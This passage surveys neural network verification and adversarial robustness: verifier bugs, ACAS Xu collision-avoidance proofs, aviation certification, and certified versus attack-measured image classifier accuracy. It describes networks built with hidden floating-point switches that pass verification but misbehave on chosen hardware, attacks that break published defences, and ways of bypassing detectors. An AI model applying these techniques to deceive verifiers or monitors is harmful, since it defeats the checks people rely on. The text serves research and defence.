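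In 2026 ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 ViT properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the instances that an attack could refute, so no tool had a counterexample that could disprove ACT's claims, and they remain impossible to judge. On the distorted digits, seven of ACT's 72 answers counted as incorrect.

### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

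Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property of a network other than the one deployed. The proof is usually about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard double precision, evaluating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ has one binary digit too many, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

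In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) attacked verifiers by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and use the result as a switch. In exact arithmetic the switch stays off and the network behaves well, so a verifier can correctly prove that it does. On hardware the attacker has chosen, the switch turns on, and the attacker can make the network behave in any way on ordinary inputs. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

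More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the verifier would still be analyzing the ideal network. Interval arithmetic can bound the deployed network's outputs if the verifier accounts for the orders of operations that give the smallest and largest results. But Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that is sound when the order varies unpredictably, and argue that building one would take far more computation. One alternative is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

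This attack requires someone to plant the switch. In a network trained honestly, rounding usually matters only when an output is very close to the limit the property sets, as with the disputed counterexamples of 2025. Earlier researchers had also misled verifiers by exploiting rounding in the solvers those verifiers use, and PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. Crandall and Papadopoulos also worried about rounding in their implementation of AKS, but they could repeat the calculation with exact integers.

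### Proofs that another program can check

One remedy is to check the verifier's answers instead of trusting them. A refutation is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample, but checking a proved property requires the verifier to output its proof.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of a proof, a tree that copies the search. Each branching point records a split, and each end point lists multipliers for the inequalities of that case. The checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers and adds the results, which should give a contradiction. In the example at the start of this section, the case $x \ge 0$ has the equation $y + b = x$ and the inequality $b \ge x - 0.5$. A violation of the property also requires $y > 0.5$. With a multiplier of 1 for each inequality, the sum is $y + b > x$, which contradicts the equation.

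*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking one such list takes time proportional to the size of the case. The checker can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. But the proof needs one list for every case, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits, and with it the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units. A network's certificate may be as long as the search that produced it, whereas an elliptic-curve certificate for a prime stays short however long the search took.

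The checker must be correct too, but it is much smaller than a verifier. Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because a mature one is a large library that runs on several kinds of hardware. The established verifier Marabou has a proof checker, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that this checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since built a checker that is itself proven correct. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combined Marabou with a SAT solver to produce proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. In their tests, the proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases. They count only a handful of verifiers that produce proofs.

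AI may make trustworthy checkers easier to build. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote checkers for the proofs of SAT solvers, and machine-checked proofs that the checkers are correct. Deliberately damaging the code exposed a gap in an early version. With two exit commands swapped, the checker still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Extending the correctness proof to the commands that announce the verdict fixed this.

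For neural networks, such checking is still optional. In both 2025 and 2026, VNN-COMP's organisers named compulsory proofs as a long-term goal but accepted a claim that a property holds unless another tool could refute it.

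## Aircraft collision avoidance: small networks and very rare failures

Exact verifiers work best on small networks with few inputs, and the networks that researchers have checked most often are meant to keep aircraft apart. Testing also has the most trouble giving enough assurance in aviation, because the failures that matter must be extremely rare. If engineers in any field prefer proofs about networks to tests, one would expect them to do so in aviation.

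### The lookup table and the 45 networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises left and right turns. Its designers computed the advice in advance by describing an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The solution is a lookup table with a score for every possible advisory in every situation.

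The table is too big for the computers on board. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. After thinning by a factor of about 180, the ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 gigabytes, but a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total could replace the 2-gigabyte table.

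Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and gives a score to each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak left, strong left, weak right, and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

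Because the network has so few inputs, a verifier can split their ranges. The inputs are also physical quantities, so an engineer can state a requirement in words, such as "If the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the network must advise a turn," and then write it as inequalities. Nobody can write a comparable rule for recognizing a stop sign from pixels.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities to ReLU units. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repeated attempts to adjust the unit's values have failed. Katz and colleagues applied it to ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The times below exclude runs that reached the time limit.

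| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 110 |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 and 4 | Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | all proved | 11 |
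| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in one region of inputs | 1 each | all proved | 83 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | undecided | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | refuted | 11 |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, refuted 36 and left 5 undecided, in about ten days of computing. Property 6 alone took 50 hours. It required 548,496 splits, a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ possible combinations of on and off.

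The 35 failures of property 2 were harmless. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may favour another turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues accepted this behaviour, so the specification was wrong, not the networks. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, but engineers had already seen it in simulations and planned to retrain the network. On these ten properties, then, Reluplex added 130 proofs but found no dangerous failure that simulation had missed.

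Current tools are much faster. The 2025 verification competition used the same ten properties and checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 instances. Kaulen and colleagues set a limit of 116 seconds per instance, or six hours altogether. α,β-CROWN decided every instance, including the five that Reluplex could not. It proved 139 and refuted 47, though some of the 47 involve networks that the properties' original definitions did not cover. For networks of this size, computing time is no longer a reason to forgo a proof.

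### Why the networks stayed on the ground

Nobody appears to have put the networks into service. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues write in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) that certified tables hold the exact decision logic used in operation, and they mention neural versions only as proposals. They propose compressing the tables without a network, using binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram stores a table of yes-or-no values as a branching graph and merges identical branches. It reproduces the original table exactly, and a program can check properties directly on the diagram.

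Christensen and colleagues keep a network but add a small table that corrects its mistakes, and they call the combination a Safety Net. The original table is finite and also serves as the specification, so a program can run the network on every entry and store the correct answer wherever the two differ. The onboard computer checks the small table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The best networks in their study get at least 97% of the entries right. For a simplified horizontal system, the combination is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table, and for a vertical one it is more than ten times smaller. The full systems' tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the tables in these research versions.

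Running the network on every entry is both a test and a proof, like the exhaustive check of the Baillie–PSW test below $2^{64}$, but the proof holds only at the grid points. An earlier Safety Net by other researchers also covered the space between them. With speeds fixed, they divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to find the boxes where the network might disagree with the table.

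So the ACAS Xu networks are a poor example of premise 3 of the warning, that users take the faster method even when the guarantee is available, because the designers kept the table rather than choosing a tested network over a proved one. Exact compression of the table is also an alternative to a verified network, much as there were alternatives to AKS for proving that a number is prime.

### Correct advice and a collision

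A proof about a network covers one output at a time, but a collision results from a series of outputs. Every second, the system reads its sensors and gives an advisory, and the aircraft's response changes the next set of inputs. Even if a network always advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, the turn could come too late, or a later advisory could reverse it. Closed-loop verification therefore covers the network and the motion of the aircraft together.

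Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this for the whole range of speeds. They made assumptions in the system's favour: perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. Round the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the network, so that it has only finitely many possible inputs.
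2. Take every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and divide these states into regions. The first attempt had 1,267,200.
3. For each region, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
4. Run the networks on the grid points there, and keep only the parts where they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
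5. Repeat from step 3. If nothing remains, that collision cannot happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

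The method took about 32 minutes to prove that the system with rounding is safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found another collision. The proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, so an operator would have to use that version for the guarantee to hold. The method works for a network of any size because it runs the network without analysing its units. But the network must have few inputs, since the grid grows quickly with each one.

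Bak and Tran also measured how well random testing would have done. Developers had earlier evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical distance between them was changing, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. In the collisions found with changing vertical distance, the aircraft the system controlled never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

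This is evidence against premise 2, that the faster method errs so rarely that its users lose nothing. The simulations don't measure the risk in real traffic, because they drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole permitted range. In a typical collision at equal altitude, the aircraft was flying at 130 feet per second and the intruder was approaching at 1,000, an unusual encounter in real traffic.

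Other researchers had needed 227 processor-hours to prove a simplified horizontal system safe at one fixed pair of speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in about a minute. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a yearly comparison of tools for such problems, and they still call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge. One of the comparison's 12 benchmarks is a vertical collision avoidance system in which the pilot can choose among several accelerations.

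### Three billion hours without a failure

A failure that could destroy an airliner has to be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually read as less than one in $10^9$ flight hours. Testing alone cannot show this. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $N$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

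$$e^{-pN} = 0.05, \qquad p = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

With one-hour trials, a bound of $10^{-9}$ requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then correct the fault, the count strictly speaking starts again, because the corrected system is a new one.

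Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a rational observer should believe. Suppose the observer starts out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees $t$ hours without a failure. The probability that the system survives another $x$ hours is

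$$\frac{t}{t+x}.$$

After 10,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance of 10,000 more. Such a test can justify confidence in a billion hours only if the observer was almost that confident beforehand. Both arguments concern conventional software, but neither depends on how the system works inside, so they apply equally to a neural network.

One reply is to run redundant programs. If two independently written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in $10^{10}$ hours. Testing each program to the 100,000-hour level takes 300,000 hours, which is feasible. Butler and Finelli answered that confirming the failures are unrelated would take as much testing as the original claim. In a small-scale experiment in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program, written separately to the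 same requirements, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Networks trained on the same lookup table are likely to share errors too.

Simulation is a better way to test for rare failures in collision avoidance than in most systems. The system's advice matters only when another aircraft is close, so the allowed failure rate per encounter is much higher than the rate per flight hour. If a dangerous encounter happened once in 100,000 flight hours, a system that failed in one of 10,000 encounters would meet the target of $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour. About 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure would support that, and a computer can run them quickly. But the result is only as good as the model that generates the encounters. It also assumes that the system does no harm outside those encounters, and Bak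 and Tran's example of an aircraft turned back into danger shows how that assumption can fail.

The remaining reply is to bring in evidence from outside the tests, and this is where a proof can help. Littlewood and John Rushby worked out one way of doing so in 2012. They considered a system with two channels, one complex and one simple, which fails only if both fail. The simple channel may be entirely free of faults, and they proved that

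$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{complex channel fails}) \times P(\text{simple channel has a fault}).$$

Here nobody has to assume that the two channels fail independently. If testing shows that the complex channel fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and the chance that the simple channel has any fault is 1 in 1,000, the system fails at most once in ten million demands. Testing alone could not establish that bound, and neither could a proof that the simple channel is correct. The proof makes a fault in that channel unlikely but not impossible, because the verifier may have a bug or the specification may be wrong, as property 2 was.

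### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace studied the use of formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) for systems that contain machine learning. They published the report of this joint project, called ForMuLA, in April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, the same application as in Collins's benchmark for the verification competition. Cofer (2023), presenting the project for Collins, said one of its goals was to propose formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" with key certification objectives. In a later research project, which had ACAS Xu as one of three test cases, EASA said ForMuLA had identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet such objectives.

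Collins has continued this work. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to bound how far a network's error can grow on inputs outside its training data. This bound is a mathematical guarantee, whereas the usual ones are statistical and hold only with a stated confidence.

EASA's general guidance leaves the choice of method more open. Christensen and colleagues cite its concept paper on AI as saying that statistical testing alone is not enough, because no finite set of tests can establish correctness over a large input space. In the concept paper, EASA asks for limits on the error with new inputs, verification against requirements, and evidence of stable behaviour throughout the intended operating conditions. In a September summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed robustness testing, validation and monitoring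 in service, but did not mention formal methods.

The rules are unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a new version of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that may operate without a human present. EASA (2026) accepted comments on this version until August.

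Industry is writing its own standard for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, through a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE (group G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114). The standard is known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026, with use cases and other supporting documents to follow in June 2027. Christensen and colleagues describe how other researchers used the committee's framework to structure an argument for certifying an ACAS Xu Safety Net. The evidence for that argument includes formal verification and performance measurements.

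No regulator appears to have approved an aircraft system based even partly on a proof about a neural network. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted machine learning applications, including one that reads runway signs, into conventional certification processes only up to level C, the third most critical of aviation's five levels. They say that standard verification methods are insufficient for the two levels above, which cover failures that could cause serious injuries or the loss of an aircraft.

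## Image classifiers: certified accuracy against accuracy under attack

Each collision-avoidance network has five inputs, and an engineer can say in words what it should do with them. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, and its best-studied requirement is that its answer should stay the same when a picture changes in ways people barely notice. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example.

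They usually limit the change by an $\ell_\infty$ radius, written $\epsilon$. A changed picture $x'$ is allowed if no colour value differs from the original $x$ by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon.$$

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value change by up to 8 in either direction. CIFAR-10, the most common data set in this research, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as horse and ship. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, and each value has up to 17 options within the radius. One picture therefore has up to $17^{3072}$ allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

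Nobody can try them all, so researchers report two figures. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network classifies every allowed picture correctly. The true share lies somewhere between them:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

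### Training on attacks and training for proofs

Ordinary training gives almost no protection against attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained one network only on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. It classified 81% of the test images correctly, but only 0.5% under attack at 8/255.

Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong or only just right. For a robust network, the quantity to reduce is the worst loss within the radius, averaged over the training pictures:

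$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x'),\, y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network $f_\theta$, and $y$ is the correct class. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so both kinds of robust training approximate it.

Adversarial training uses the loss on a picture found by an attack. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the allowed range, and repeats this about ten times. The loss on the resulting picture is a lower bound on the worst loss, because a stronger attack might find a picture with a higher one.

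Certified training uses an upper bound computed from interval bounds, the loosest that verifiers use. Training with tighter relaxations produces worse networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to interval bounds responding more smoothly to changes in the weights.

The earlier example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, shows what such training looks for. Interval bounds put its maximum at 1 instead of 0.5, but another network computes exactly the same function:

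$$y = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\bigr).$$

The inner unit lies between 0 and 1, so the outer unit and $y$ both lie between 0 and 0.5, and the interval bound is now exact. Certified training steers the weights towards networks of this kind, much as a cryptographer can construct a prime together with a proof that it is prime, instead of having to prove that a given number is prime.

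A prime built in this way is as useful as any other, but a network trained to be easier to verify usually classifies ordinary pictures less well. Training on interval bounds penalises any network in which one unit cancels another. Rewriting the network doesn't always help, as Baader and colleagues' result about the larger of two numbers showed. The training then produces a simpler function that is less able to tell classes apart.

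Recent methods therefore mix the two losses,

$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{attack}} + w\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

and leave the proof to an exact verifier after training. The interval loss is so pessimistic that it needs very little weight. On a data set with 200 classes, Melis and colleagues tried values of $w$ from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering $w$ raised ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

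Their own method starts with an adversarially trained teacher network. A student network of the same design is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs even when its own input is under attack, while the interval loss keeps the student's robustness provable.

### Where the figures stand

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the results on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for accuracy under attack. The leading entries for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, both use MeanSparse, a technique from 2024. RobustBench has no category for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the table lists a teacher network from Melis and colleagues instead. The certified results come from Melis and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and from De Palma for a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. All figures are percentages of test pictures.

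| Data and radius | Network | Unchanged pictures | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers, adversarial training | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers, certified training | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, leader on RobustBench | 93.6 | 75.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers, adversarial training | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
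| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers, certified training | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, leader on RobustBench | 78.8 | 62.1 | – |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | Seven layers, adversarial training | 40.3 | 25.3 | about 0 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | Seven layers, certified training | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 |

SortNet needs no search for a proof, because its design ensures that if no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$, no class's score changes by more than $\epsilon$. If the winning score leads by more than $2\epsilon$, no allowed change can alter the answer, so running the network once is enough to certify that answer. De Palma notes that extra computer-generated training images improve networks of this type, so the best certified accuracy at 8/255 is probably a little above 40%.

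Neither certified accuracy nor accuracy under attack has improved much lately. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) finds that progress in certified training at 8/255 has stalled. A 2019 method that trains on interval bounds without an attack still reaches 35.3% certified accuracy, half a point less than the best ReLU network in the table. At 2/255 the newer methods have gained more, from 56% to 65%.

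The published certified figures may also be slightly too high. Researchers commonly adjust their training settings on the same test pictures they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate pictures, the results were always worse. Each proof is still valid for its own picture, but the share of provable pictures is a statistical estimate. For a new picture with no recorded class, a verifier can prove only that the answer stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct.

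Adversarial training does its heavy computation before the network goes into use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255 after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Because each training step includes an attack, it takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

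With certified training, the proofs take much of the time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 and 1,585 hours verifying the best networks from two training methods at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing how the methods compared.

### Splitting the gap

At 8/255, the best accuracy under attack exceeds the best certified accuracy of a ReLU network by 39.4 points. The seven-layer networks of Melis and colleagues make it possible to divide this gap, because the teacher and the student have the same design:

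- 33.3 points separate the leader on RobustBench from the small teacher network (75.3% against 42.0%). Both figures come from attacks.
- 5.3 points separate the teacher from the student trained for proofs (42.0% against 36.7%), again under attack.
- 0.9 points separate the student's accuracy under attack from its certified accuracy (36.7% against 35.8%).

Only the last part comes from loose or unfinished proofs, so a perfect verifier could raise the student's certified accuracy by at most 0.9 points. At 2/255, training for proofs lowers accuracy under attack by 4.0 points, and the verifier leaves another 3.3 points undecided.

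This doesn't mean verifiers are nearly good enough for networks in general. For the teachers, loose proofs account for the whole gap. De Palma gave a verifier up to ten minutes per picture on similar teacher networks, and it proved robustness for 1.2% of 500 pictures at 2/255 and for none at 8/255. Certified training removes most of this difficulty by changing the network, but it also makes it less accurate. On unchanged pictures, the student at 8/255 is 20 points less accurate than its teacher.

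The 33-point difference comes from a larger network, more data and better training. It would be unfair to attribute all of it to the guarantee, since nobody has put comparable resources into certified training. But certified training may benefit less from scale, because the error in interval bounds grows with the depth of the network. De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius.

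These figures support premise 1 of the warning, that the stronger guarantee has much greater drawbacks, though the main drawback is lower accuracy rather than longer computing time. They also make it reasonable to decline the guarantee. Future attacks would have to lower the RobustBench leader's accuracy under attack by 35 points to bring it down to SortNet's certified 40.4%. The leader also classifies 93.6% of unchanged pictures correctly, compared with 54.8% for SortNet.

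Many users also have reason to decline adversarial training, because it lowers accuracy on unchanged pictures and doesn't benefit anyone who expects no attacks. The leader is 5.9 points less accurate on such pictures than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and Bunzel puts the loss on ImageNet at 12.2 points.

### Defences that passed their own tests

The best argument for guarantees in this field is that testing has often been wrong. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that had no proofs and had just been accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. An attack such as PGD follows the slope of the loss, so a defence can stop it by making the slope flat, random or jagged, but the adversarial examples still exist. The researchers worked around these slopes and broke six of the seven defences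 completely and the other one partly.

Developers then learned to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. But in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the published defences they selected, most of which had passed such tests.

One remedy was to take the choice of attack away from the developer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and one changes random squares of the picture without using the gradient. The classifier counts as robust on a picture only if all four attacks fail.

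In their measurements, accuracy depended heavily on the attack. One classifier kept 73% accuracy at 8/255 against the random squares but only 7% against a version of PGD, and 6% against all four attacks together. For adversarially trained networks, the new measurements were usually close to the reported figures. One network, tested with a different measure of change, had a reported accuracy of 71.6% and a measured accuracy of 67.7%.

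*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) used AutoAttack as the standard test for more than 120 models. Its developers also invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, because they expected new defences to overfit to a fixed test.

### Whether the standard test has held up

Accuracy measured under standard attacks has not held up for new kinds of defence. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that processes a picture at several resolutions with random noise added, then combines predictions from several layers of the network by voting. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured its accuracy at 62% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They then built an attack for this defence that replaced the voting rule with a plain average, which restored a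 usable gradient, and averaged that gradient over many random runs. Accuracy fell to 11% on 100 test pictures. They needed no new techniques, and wrote that empirical defences not based on adversarial training "all end up broken without exception".

Attack results can also be wrong. In an earlier version of the same work, a bug let the attack change pictures by up to ten times the allowed amount, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. Fort found the error, and for the new version the attackers saved their adversarial examples and checked them with a separate program.

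Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found another blind spot. Some defences give each real class a "dummy" partner, so that a CIFAR-10 classifier has 20 outputs. The classifier learns to label attacked pictures of a horse "dummy horse", which the system reports as "horse". AutoAttack only tries to push the "horse" score below some other score, and the "dummy horse" score is the easiest to raise, so the attack ends with a picture that the system still classifies correctly. When Yu and colleagues attacked both scores at once, the accuracy of a leading defence of this type fell from 58.6% to 29.5%.

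AutoAttack's results for plain adversarial training have held up much better. The student networks of Melis and colleagues allow a direct check, because upper and lower bounds on their true robust accuracy are known. AutoAttack missed failures on at most 0.9% of the test pictures at 8/255 and at most 3.3% at 2/255. This supports premise 2, that the method that needs less computation is rarely wrong, but only for these networks. Certified training makes them unusually regular, and the same check is impossible for a network that no verifier can handle.

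The current record, set with MeanSparse, is less certain than the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with adversarial training alone. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal signals, which might also hide gradients that an attack needs. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested the method with an adaptive attack that was stronger than ordinary PGD, and most of the improvement remained. However, they report this test for ResNet-18, a far smaller network than the record holder.

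Unlike these figures, a certified accuracy cannot fall when someone invents a better attack, though verifier bugs and rounding can still undermine it.

### Are small pixel changes the failures that matter?

Critics of this research doubt that the guarantee covers the right inputs. An attacker who can alter a picture file can usually alter it by more than 8 steps per colour value. An attacker who can reach only the physical object might put a sticker on it, which changes a few pixels a lot instead of all of them slightly. In their survey of verification methods, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out that a proof against one such local pattern doesn't carry over to another of similar size.

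Harmless changes can fall outside the radius too. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along a sharp edge between black and white by 255 steps. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) recounts earlier findings that shifts and rotations fool even state-of-the-art models. Changing the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 pictures while keeping their brightness can reduce accuracy to below 10%.

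The radius can also include pictures that no longer belong to their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and some no longer looked like their original class. They estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures at 8/255 no longer fit their labels, and that people would score only about 90% on the test. The specification is wrong for those pictures, as was one of the properties for the collision-avoidance networks, and a network that met it would misclassify them. According to their projections, adversarial training would level off near the same 90%, and getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

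Robust accuracy at a single radius also doesn't show how much change each picture tolerates beyond that radius. Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that two networks with the same robust accuracy may differ greatly in this respect. They propose finding the largest provably safe change for every picture and comparing the distributions. They could do this for small networks that read handwritten digits, but exact verification needed too much computation to give precise results for some of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

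Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. Even simple detectors recognise the images it produces almost perfectly, and more easily at higher resolutions. But Lorenz and colleagues also found other attacks that succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detectors in 2017 with attacks designed to fool both the detector and the classifier.

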